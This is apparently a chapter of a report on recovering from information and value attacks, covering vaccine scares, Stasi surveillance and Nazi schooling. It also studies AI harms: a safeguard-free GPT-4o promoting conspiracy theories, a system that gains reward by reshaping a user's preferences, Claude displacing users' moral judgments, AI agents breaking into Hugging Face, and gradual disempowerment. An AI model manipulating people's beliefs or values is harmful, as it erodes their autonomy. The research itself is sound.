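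AI can spread false beliefs about as effectively as it corrects them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version was nearly as effective at promoting the theories. Instructing it to use only accurate information cut the rise to 4.6 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories, but an attacker can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

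The false beliefs in this study were easy to reverse. After participants had talked to the version without safeguards, the researchers told them the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, and the people responsible for the deception admitted it. Someone who had heard the same claims for a year from apparently credible sources, with no such admission, would probably be harder to convince that they were false.

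### Calling real evidence fake

An attacker may only need to make people doubt true evidence, not believe a particular falsehood. The "liar's dividend" is what politicians gain when they dismiss a true story as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, followed by responses the researchers had written for the politicians.

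When the scandal appeared as text, a politician who claimed it was fake had 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations more support than one who said nothing. In one experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Claiming the scandal was fake worked better than apologizing, and even supporters of the opposing party became less opposed to the politician.

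False denials mostly failed against video, raising support in only one of four tests. The tests ran in 2021 and 2022, and video may become less persuasive as people see more convincing AI-made fakes. A single false denial had no measurable effect on trust in the media, although no more than a third of participants trusted the media to begin with. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could erase the politician's gain in support. The damage can therefore be repaired, as long as people can recognize a trustworthy fact-checker.

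Outside a survey, doubt about a recording can have serious consequences. Schiff and colleagues note that in Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake, or AI-made forgery, helped spur a failed military coup.

### Many voices from one source

People often judge a claim by how many others support it. That makes sense if the others are independent. Suppose an account is three times as likely to report an event if it happened. Reports from five independent accounts then multiply the odds that it happened by 3⁵, or 243. If one operator runs all five accounts and would have posted the story whether or not it was true, their reports are no evidence, but a reader who takes them for separate people will be almost certain that the event happened.

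Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of cooperating AI agents could create this false impression of agreement by imitating how people behave in groups. They do not measure how many people such a network would persuade. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, considers these networks plausible in the near future and describes their full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched". Gaps in the languages and data that AI models learn from may hold back fully autonomous campaigns there.

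The greatest danger from such networks may be that they make falsehoods harder to correct. They can repeat a claim at almost no cost, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when a claim has been repeated.

Propaganda can also reach people through the chatbots they use to check facts. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so if a network fills the web with articles that make the same false claim, a chatbot may find them and repeat the claim. Telling the chatbot to be accurate would help much less here than it did in the GPT-4o experiment, because its sources would be false. That experiment shows how far a chatbot can shift someone's beliefs, but not how often propaganda gets into ordinary answers, because the researchers had told the AI which side to argue.

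### Provenance labels and detection tools

A provenance label is a signed record, attached to a photo or video, that lists the device or program that made it and any later edits. The camera signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the file has been changed since. Labels help against the liar's dividend because honest people can use them to show that a recording is genuine.

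As of 2026, some cameras, phones and AI image generators attach labels in a shared format called C2PA, but many do not, and taking a screenshot usually removes them, so people can infer little from a missing label. A valid label shows where a file came from, but the scene may still be staged. Wider use could even increase the liar's dividend for a time, because if people start to expect a label, a politician can more easily dismiss genuine footage from a witness whose old phone doesn't add one.

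Detection tools look for signs that AI made a file, so they need no cooperation from whoever made it. But, as in personnel screening, even a low error rate produces many false alarms when most files are real. If 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, a tool that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real videos will flag 90 fakes and 495 real videos. A politician caught on one of those 495 real videos could cite the tool as proof of innocence. Detectors are more useful for choosing which videos to investigate than for settling whether a video is real.

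The most reliable way to check a claim is often to find independent evidence, such as footage from a second camera or a witness whom a reporter can visit. This works however good fakes become, but an attacker can produce new claims much faster than reporters can check them this way.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Corrupted information makes other attacks harder to detect. If false hospital reports hide an outbreak and delay the response by 15 days, infections that double every three days will grow 32-fold during the delay. Auditors looking for a bribe also need accurate payment records, and judges reviewing an emergency decree need to know whether there is an emergency.

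An attacker can also hide a real warning among false ones. If 1,000 reports arrive in a day and investigators can check only 10, a real report has a 1 percent chance of being checked that day, unless investigators can tell which reports deserve attention.

Independent measurements make this kind of attack harder. To hide an outbreak, an attacker might have to falsify hospital admissions, death registrations and wastewater tests consistently. But these sources can all fail at once if their results pass through one ministry's database. Laboratories and hospitals can avoid this weakness by publishing their own figures as well as sending them to the ministry. Even accurate warnings do little good, however, if people no longer trust those who issue them.

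## How long does public trust take to recover?

Public trust has sometimes recovered within a year or two of a scandal, but in other cases it had not fully recovered decades later. It tended to recover fastest when the product people feared was safe and someone the doubters already trusted vouched for it. Distrust lasted longest when an institution really had abused people.

### How researchers measure trust

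*Trust and Biomedical Research Engagement of Minority and Under-Represented Communities in Mississippi* describes trust as the belief that a person, group or organization will act in one's best interest. *Medical mistrust in racial minorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* defines medical mistrust as a lack of confidence in doctors, researchers or health agencies. This can mean fearing harm from treatment, doubting what officials say, or suspecting their motives.

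The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Surveys are cheap and can repeat the same question for decades, but respondents don't have to act on their answers. Researchers therefore also look at what people do, such as whether they vaccinate their children or see a doctor when they are ill. But behavior can have causes other than trust, and parents may skip a vaccine because the clinic is far away.

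People's fear of medical research does not always match their willingness to take part in it. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a questionnaire that measured willingness separately from fear of becoming a "guinea pig". Black respondents were more afraid than white respondents but about equally willing to take part. A researcher who measured only fear would have wrongly expected Black respondents to be less willing.

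### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his study, students rated how far each of 45 invented news items would raise or lower their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. The only item that raised trust substantially was an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

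Slovic offered several reasons for the asymmetry. An accident is a definite event that newspapers report, while a year without accidents is hard to notice. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible. And distrust can sustain itself, because people who avoid an institution never have the good experiences that might change their minds.

The students rated imaginary events, so the experiment did not measure how long real distrust lasts. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested the idea in two surveys about the nuclear industry and the food supply, and found that both people's existing trust and whether the news was good or bad mattered. An institution that people already trust may therefore survive a scandal that would ruin a less trusted one.

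### Two vaccine scares

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Later research found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. In England, the share of children who had received the vaccine by their second birthday fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. It did not return to 92 percent until 2012–13.

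We can measure the total loss with the same triangle that engineers use for damaged services. A fall of 12 percentage points over about six years, followed by a recovery over nine, adds up to

½ × 15 × 12 = 90 percentage-point-years.

That is equivalent to 90 percent of the children born in a single year reaching the age of two without the vaccine. Some received it later, but many did not. When measles broke out around Swansea in Wales in 2012 and 2013, it infected many older children and teenagers who had missed the vaccine during the scare. Confidence among new parents had recovered by then, but that did not protect children whose parents had refused years earlier.

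Coverage in England has since fallen again, to about 89 percent in 2023–24. This second decline followed no comparable scandal, and difficulty getting appointments may explain part of it.

A scare in the Philippines caused a much steeper fall in vaccine confidence. In November 2017 the drug company Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine could make the disease more severe in people who had never had dengue. The government had already given the vaccine to more than 800,000 children. *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2019) compared surveys from 2015 and 2018. The share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93 to 32 percent, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82 to 21 percent.

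These figures come from a before-and-after comparison, so other events between the surveys may have contributed to the fall. The fall also includes people who moved only from "strongly agree" to "agree". Because the second survey took place within a year of Sanofi's announcement, it cannot show how long the damage lasted.

### The CIA's sham vaccination campaign

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city, as cover for collecting DNA from children in the compound. The health workers he hired did not know its real purpose. US forces killed bin Laden that May, and in July *The Guardian* exposed the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban used the news to portray vaccinators as spies and to promote an older claim that the polio vaccine was a plot to sterilize Muslims.

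*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimates the damage by comparing children born before and after the exposure, in districts with more or less support for Islamist parties. The researchers expected the Taliban's message to reach and convince more parents where that support was strong. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts at the 90th percentile of support, relative to districts at the 10th.

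A loss of trust is the most likely explanation. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. Before the exposure, vaccination rates had followed similar trends in both kinds of district. Afterwards, the number of vaccination drives changed similarly in both, so a shortage of vaccine probably wasn't the cause. Polio vaccination rates fell by about three percentage points more among girls than among boys, which fits the versions of the sterilization rumor that said the vaccine targeted girls.

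Distrust also spread beyond the vaccine used in the ruse. Parents in the affected districts became less likely to vaccinate their children against polio, measles and diphtheria. They were also less likely to consult a doctor when a child fell ill, and more likely to turn to spiritualists, homeopaths and other informal healers. A loss of trust can be a common-cause failure, in which one deception weakens several health programs at once.

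The effect was smaller for children born after mid-2012, about a year after the exposure. Around that time, vaccinators began working with local religious leaders and carrying religious rulings and videos that endorsed the vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest this may partly explain the improvement, but they did not test it separately.

The study measures only differences between districts, so it would have missed a fall in trust that was equal everywhere. It also had no data for the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where the Taliban banned vaccination drives and violence against health workers was worst. The total damage may therefore have been greater, and recovery slower, than the study's figures suggest.

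### Damage that lasted for decades

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed untreated. The Service withheld treatment even after penicillin had become an effective cure. The study ended after a journalist revealed it in 1972.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, compared trends among older Black men with those in other groups before and after the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed in 1972, and looked for larger changes closer to Tuskegee. Among older Black men, the exposure coincided with more medical mistrust, fewer visits to doctors and hospitals, and higher mortality. They estimate that it cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35 percent of the 1980 gap between Black and white men.

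This is a very large effect for a news story. In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (*Econ Journal Watch*, 2024), Robert Kaestner challenged the analysis, though he accepts that such an experiment could plausibly have created mistrust. According to the journal's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Econ Journal Watch, new issue* (2024), Alsan and Wanamaker only "purport to show" a causal link to mortality. Their estimate depends on the assumption that, without the revelation, the health of Black men near Tuskegee would have changed in step with that of the comparison groups. Economic and medical changes in the South during the 1970s could have affected the groups differently. The evidence that Tuskegee damaged trust is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of lost years of life.

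Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial authorities in Central Africa forced villagers to undergo examinations and injections for sleeping sickness. Some of the drugs had severe side effects, including blindness and death. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) uses colonial archives to compare places by how often the campaigns visited them. About half a century after the campaigns ended, people in the heavily visited places were less likely to vaccinate their children and more likely to refuse a free blood test. These places may already have differed from the others in ways the archives don't record, but the refusals suggest that communities can pass distrust on to people who never met the colonial doctors.

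### Life after the Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on ordinary citizens who secretly reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. In the 1980s about one percent of the population were informers. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, so any remaining damage comes from past surveillance.

Each Stasi district office chose its own recruitment strategy, so neighboring counties in different districts could have very different numbers of informers even though they were otherwise alike. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) compared these counties and followed people over time, grouping them by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

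A county with one standard deviation more informers (more than a third of the average number) later had:

- trust in strangers lower by about 0.1 standard deviations
- 4.5 percentage points fewer people who intended to vote
- monthly incomes lower by about €84.

The surveys measured trust in strangers only in 2003 and 2008, when the damage was still visible 13 and 18 years after the Stasi's end. Political interest, which they measured much more often, was already lower in 1990–92 in counties with more informers and partly recovered in the 2000s. But fewer than half the original respondents remained in the sample by 2005, which makes the late recovery hard to measure.

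The finding depends heavily on comparing neighboring counties. Across East Germany, counties with more informers had slightly higher trust in strangers. Lichter and colleagues think the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that started with more trust and better economic prospects, which would hide the harm in a simple comparison. In support of their method, they found no systematic differences between the neighboring counties in turnout, unemployment or religion in the 1920s and 1930s. The version of the study they published in 2021 also reports persistently lower trust.

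### Cases of quick recovery

Studies of lasting damage to trust probably give too gloomy a picture, because researchers who find no effect may never publish, whereas finding that a scandal still affects people 50 years later is a striking result. At least two other vaccine scares ended much sooner than the one over MMR.

In 2003 the government of Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, suspended polio vaccination after religious and political leaders claimed that the vaccine could make women infertile. Many people there also remembered a 1996 Pfizer drug trial in which families said nobody had properly asked for their consent. Kano resumed vaccination about a year later, after further tests and a switch to vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. The boycott led to the virus spreading from Nigeria to countries that had eliminated it, and some parents continued to refuse the vaccine after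 vaccination resumed.

In Ireland, parents' groups blamed the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer, for chronic illness in girls. Uptake fell from 87 percent in the 2014–15 school year to about 51 percent two years later. Health organizations, cancer charities and women's groups then campaigned together for the vaccine, and Laura Brennan, a young woman dying of cervical cancer, spoke publicly in favor of it. Uptake rose above 60 percent within a year of its lowest point, still well short of its earlier level.

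| Recovery | Case | Initial damage | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within years | Polio vaccine in Kano | State suspended vaccination | Resumed after about a year |
| Within years, partial | HPV vaccine in Ireland | Uptake fell from 87 to about 51 percent | Above 60 percent a year later |
| Within years, partial | Sham campaign in Pakistan | Vaccination fell 23 to 39 percent in districts with strong Islamist support, relative to others | Smaller effect on children born after about a year |
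| Within decades | MMR vaccine in England | Coverage fell from about 92 to 80 percent | Back to 92 percent nine years after the low |
| No full recovery observed | Dengue vaccine in the Philippines | Strong belief that vaccines are important fell from 93 to 32 percent | Last survey came within a year |
| No full recovery observed | Stasi informers | Trust in strangers about 0.1 standard deviations lower | Still lower after 13 to 18 years |
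| No full recovery observed | Tuskegee study | Disputed estimate of up to 1.5 years of life expectancy lost | Mistrust persists |
| No full recovery observed | Colonial medicine in Central Africa | Fewer vaccinations, more refused blood tests | Still visible about 50 years later |

The quick cases all involved safe vaccines, so closer inspection helped the health authorities. In each case, people outside those authorities, such as clerics and patients, supported the vaccine. Parents of each new group of children also made their own decision, so coverage could rise even if nobody who had refused changed their mind.

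These similarities don't fully explain the speed of recovery. The MMR vaccine was also safe, and doctors defended it throughout, yet recovery in England took nine years. One difference may be that British newspapers kept presenting the link to autism as an open question. We can't say how much any single measure helped, because there are so few cases and no comparison between places that recruited trusted supporters and places that didn't.

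An attacker could also prevent recovery by striking again. After the low in 2003–04, MMR coverage in England rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points a year. If a second scare had started five years later, coverage would still have been more than five points below its original level. Repeated scares could hold coverage down indefinitely, even if people would have recovered from any one of them alone.

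### Trust today

Trust in the US government has been low for most of the past half-century. In September 2025, 17 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, compared with 77 percent in 1964. Trust can grow quickly, as it did when the figure briefly rose above half after the attacks of September 2001. But the figure soon fell again and has not exceeded 30 percent since 2007.

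Health agencies started with more public trust but have lost some of it. In a January 2026 survey by the health research organization KFF, just under half of Americans said they trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable information about vaccines, down from 63 percent in September 2023. Much of the recent fall was among Democrats, after a new administration changed the agency's leadership and its vaccine advice. Republicans had lost trust earlier, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

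The British Social Attitudes survey published in June 2025 found that only 12 percent of people trusted governments to put the nation's interests above their own party's most of the time, a record low. In late 2024, 94 percent of Britons told the polling company Ipsos that they trusted nurses to tell the truth, compared with 11 percent for politicians. In an emergency, a nurse might therefore persuade people who would ignore a minister.

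### When distrust is deserved

A fall in trust is not always harmful. *Black women in HIV research* calls Black Americans' mistrust of health care "justified", given a long history of medical abuse. The men in the Tuskegee syphilis study would have been better off if they had trusted the Public Health Service less. In East Germany, people who suspected a colleague of being an informer were sometimes right.

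How much distrust is reasonable depends on how likely deception is and how much it would cost. Suppose that following an agency's advice brings a benefit of 1 when the agency is honest and a loss of 10 when it is not. If *p* is the chance that it is dishonest, following the advice is worthwhile on average only when

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 10,

or when *p* is below 1 in 11, about 9 percent. An agency that has deceived people before may exceed that limit for good reason, even if most of its advice is sound.

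In Pakistan, justified and unjustified distrust were hard to separate. Parents were right that a vaccination campaign had served as cover for spies. But refusing the vaccine was a dangerous mistake, because polio was still circulating, the vaccine did not sterilize anyone, and the chance that any given vaccinator worked for the CIA was tiny. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that districts where support for Islamist parties was one standard deviation higher each had about 0.8 additional polio cases a year, nearly double the average.

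An institution that has deceived people therefore needs to become more trustworthy and let outsiders confirm that it has. After the deans of 12 public health schools protested, the White House announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programs as cover again. Parents in Pakistan had no way to check that promise. The citizens' board in Slovic's experiment would have given people more assurance than a promise, because it could shut the plant down.

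Independent checks matter most when an attacker may have captured the institution. A captured health agency could use respected doctors and clerics to regain the public's trust, just as an honest one would, and people would then be more willing to follow the attacker's instructions.

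## What happens when victims no longer want to recover?

Parents who distrust a health agency still want healthy children, so honest officials can appeal to that shared aim. Value alteration, in which an attacker changes people's values for its own benefit, could remove the shared aim too, along with any wish to recover.

No attacker is known to have changed a whole society so completely that its people no longer wanted to recover. Nazi schooling was one of the most determined attempts. By the strictest measure, it affected a minority of the children who went through it, but the effect was still detectable about 60 years later. It is unknown whether AI systems are changing their users' values, because the available studies could not detect a successful change.

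### A loss that looks like a gain

Suppose Anna owns a farm. On a scale of 0 to 10, she rates keeping it (option A) at 10, and giving it to a religious leader and working there unpaid (option B) at 2. Over two years the leader changes what she cares about, until she rates A at 2 and B at 10. Then she gives him the farm.

Anna has gone from 10 to 2 by her earlier preferences, and from 2 to 10 by her later ones. A researcher who asked her at the start and again at the end how satisfied she was would record 10 both times and might conclude that nothing had happened. Cook and Graham's measure of compensation, the smallest sum that would make up for a loss, doesn't reveal the harm either, because Anna would ask for nothing and someone might have to pay her to take the farm back.

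*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies the same puzzle in AI systems that can influence the preferences they are meant to serve. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates being shown them at −100. One exposure makes him a believer, after which he rates each exposure at +100. The total after three exposures depends on which of Bob's preferences count.

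| Preferences that count | Total after three exposures |
|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences throughout | −300 |
| Bob's preferences at the time of each exposure | +100 |
| Bob's final preferences throughout | +300 |

A system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even if nobody intended it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar incentive. They liken the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, to counting only a person's final preferences.

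Counting only the original preferences would protect Bob here. But if he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one, even if he later began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count and find flaws in all eight. Some allow influence that people would not want, and others make the system so cautious that it often does nothing. Bob's numbers are invented, so the example shows how an incentive can arise but not how strongly it affects any real system.

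### Sour grapes and desired dystopias

Philosophers discussed this kind of change long before modern AI. In a fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to describe people who stop wanting what they cannot have. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* says that Elster saw this change as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of an unreachable desire. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Elster worried that a society that aimed only to satisfy people's wants would see no harm in denying them things they had stopped wanting in this way.

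An attacker could exploit this tendency by removing an option and waiting for people to stop missing it, without persuading anyone. For example, twenty years after a regime bans elections, many citizens might sincerely believe that voting never mattered.

But adapting can also be sensible. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. A dancer who loses a leg and comes to love teaching has built a good life, and it would be wrong to treat her love of teaching as a sign that something is wrong with her.

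In her 2011 book on adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, Serene Khader considers how a preference affects a person's life. She worries about preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. These criteria would distinguish the dancer from a woman who has come to believe she deserves less food than her husband. Outsiders can also improve the woman's conditions and see whether her preference changes. However, this approach requires rough agreement on what flourishing is, and a skilled attacker might create a preference that survives better conditions.

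In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) considers the same problem for a whole civilization. One of his types of existential catastrophe is an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but remains locked into a terrible form. If a few rulers enforce the dystopia, most people would leave it if they could, so the rulers' fall might be enough to end it. In what Ord calls a desired dystopia, most people want to live that way, and they might rebuild the same system if its government fell.

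### Can people defend their values?

In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that attackers who use AI have an advantage over defenders. An AI system that learns to manipulate people gets clear feedback, because it can check whether its targets have adopted the new value or started to act on it. A defensive system would have to distinguish manipulation from useful argument, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but they would lose the chance to learn from others and correct their own moral mistakes.

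People who are certain of simple values can more easily protect those values from manipulation. Someone who wants only to glorify a particular god can have an AI block every message that might cause doubt. People who are still working out what matters have to keep listening to others, which leaves them exposed to manipulation.

Dai also warned that helpful systems could corrupt values by accident. A system asked to find what a person enjoys most might find something as hard to give up as an addictive drug. A system asked for moral guidance might produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

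One reply is that people can reason carefully and notice when an argument leads to a strange conclusion. Human reasoning has, after all, coped with a world very different from the one it evolved in. Dai answered that this defense might fail against a much stronger persuader, and cited Nazism and cults as cases where human persuaders had already overcome it.

In the experiments on AI persuasion, the effects of a single conversation mostly faded within months, so lasting changes would probably require much longer exposure. The evidence on years of exposure comes from older methods of persuasion.

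### Children who grew up under the Nazis

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to measure how much Nazi teaching about Jews persisted. Under the Nazis, schools taught racial hatred throughout the curriculum. Young Germans also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology.

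Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed anti-Semites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world. Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6 percent met this definition. After adjusting for education and other differences, they found that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it. These people were 6 to 15 years old when the regime fell, and they answered the surveys 51 or 61 years later.

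Indoctrination worked best where it confirmed existing prejudice. It added an estimated 4 percentage points in towns where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes before the First World War, and about 8 points where those parties had averaged 10 percent. Towns with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members showed no larger effect. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth groups, which reached children everywhere, probably mattered most.

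People born in the 1930s also lived through war and defeat as children, which could have shaped their attitudes in other ways. But that would not easily explain why the effect was larger in towns with a history of anti-Semitic voting.

The study also gives some grounds for hope. About nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not meet the strict definition when surveyed, although on average they were still more hostile to Jews than other Germans. No comparable survey exists from 1945, so we can't tell how many of them never absorbed the teaching and how many later gave it up.

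### Attachment to AI systems

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as the loss of a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests, and said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

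The protests show that some people will campaign to keep an AI system, but they don't show that the system changed those people's values. Lonely users may have found something they had always wanted, and others preferred the way GPT-4o wrote. There was also no attacker. OpenAI was trying to withdraw the model, and the users resisted. But if investigators found that a popular system had been manipulating people, the first step toward recovery would be to turn it off, and its users might object.

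Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used Claude models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. In the severe cases of replaced value judgments, users systematically left moral judgments to Claude.

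Severe potential of each type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some type, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or should leave a partner. Claude sometimes gave a firm verdict, calling the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely pushed back.

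Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some had sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgments had become distorted, but their method could detect one only if the user recognized the harm in the same conversation, and a user whose values had really changed would not regret the change.

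In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. Like the satisfaction survey in Anna's case, ratings reveal a harm only if the victim recognizes it.

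These ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show that users liked the harmful part, and people who leave ratings may not be typical users. An Anthropic model that predicts which answers people prefer, the kind used to train chatbots, neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such answers in a test on 360 artificial prompts. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether anyone's values changed over months of use.

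### Education changes values too

A teacher who gets a bully to care about other children changes what the bully wants, much as the religious leader changed what Anna wants. If every such change counted as damage, defenders would have to protect the bully's cruelty. Carroll and colleagues show that we cannot tell which changes are harmful from the numbers alone, because the same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems good. For example, if Bob hates exercise until a coach gets him to love it, most people will side with the Bob who loves it.

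The table compares four possible tests for telling manipulation from education.

| A change is harmful if... | Harmful change the test misses | Acceptable change it condemns |
|---|---|---|
| the influencer lied | A sect recruits people with true but one-sided claims | A father exaggerates the dangers of smoking, and his son learns to value his health |
| the person had no alternatives | A companion app slowly isolates a user who could delete it at any time | A country requires all children to attend school |
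| the influencer benefited | A fanatic ruins his followers' lives and his own | A paid piano teacher passes on a love of music |
| the person would object after learning everything | Anna hears exactly how the leader changed her and thanks him | A student learns that a donor funded her degree to win her loyalty, and resents it, though she gained from her studies |

Full disclosure leaves the decision to the person affected, but it is an unreliable test because the attacker has already changed that person's values. Some Germans who grew up under the Nazi regime remained committed anti-Semites even though they had decades to learn about its crimes.

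We could also consult the person as they were before the change. Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI system should influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would be at least as happy with the result as with the system doing nothing. This rule would protect Anna, because her earlier self would refuse to give up the farm. But the bully's earlier self would also refuse the teacher's help, and in Bob's example the rule allows only inaction.

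The tests are more useful together. Nazi schooling involved lies and compulsion, and it served the people who ran it, so we can recognize it as indoctrination without asking its former pupils. The companion app is harder to judge because its user is free to leave and says they are happy. Investigators could start by checking for deception and the loss of alternatives, since neither check requires them to decide first whose values are right.

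### Who could still start a recovery?

Outsiders can still see the loss because the attacker has not changed their values, and they can sometimes intervene, as Allied armies did in 1945 when they ended Nazi control of German schools. But a foreign power has its own interests, and conquerors have often claimed that the people they ruled did not know what was good for them. An attacker could make the same claim and offer to "re-educate" opponents whose values had supposedly been corrupted. Outsiders do less harm if they restore alternatives, such as a free press and a safe way to leave, and let people choose for themselves.

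Help may also come from within the affected group, because an attacker is unlikely to change everyone. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of changing each of 500 villagers, and the outcomes were independent, there would be only a 0.7 percent chance that nobody was left to object. But the outcomes are not independent when villagers share a school and a chatbot, and the majority could silence a handful of dissenters.

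Later generations may recover what their parents lost. Committed anti-Semitism was about a third as common among Germans born after 1950 as among those born in the 1930s. But Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found evidence in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* that parents pass anti-Semitic attitudes on to their children. Their later study found that in towns where Nazi indoctrination had been most effective, even people born after 1975 were more anti-Semitic than the towns' earlier history would predict. Younger Germans also went to schools the Nazis no longer ran, whereas an attacker who kept control of the schools could shape each new generation.

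People can also bind themselves before an attacker reaches them. Anna could have put the farm in a trust that could not give it away without her sister's consent. Germany's postwar constitution bars even a unanimous parliament from passing an amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy.

Such commitments protect bad values as well as good ones. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. A waiting period carries less of this risk because it only delays a decision. All these commitments also need someone to enforce them, and Anna's sister or Germany's judges may no longer want to if the attacker has changed their values.

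### Losing influence without an attacker

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control over the systems they depend on without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI systems gradually take over the work and produce more of the culture, people lose that power, even though each replacement may look sensible by itself.

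Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how this might begin. People working with AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, even if their work reflected human values less well. Culture might then change what people want. Children who grow up with stories and companions made by AI might come to prefer whatever AI supplies most cheaply, and never miss what it replaced.

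*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing unrest or by leaving too few customers to pay for better AI, and either might give people time to change course while they still wanted to. If progress did continue, catching attackers would not prevent this kind of loss, because the companies and customers responsible would have done nothing that anyone recognized as an attack.

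## Can detecting and stopping the attacker do better?

When a loss has an attacker behind it, defenders can try to stop the attacker before they do any damage. This could prevent even irreversible harms, but against those it has to succeed almost every time, and it depends on evidence and officials that an attacker may be able to corrupt. It can also be slow. When AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody worked out where they came from until a week after the break-in ended.

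### The case against relying on resilience

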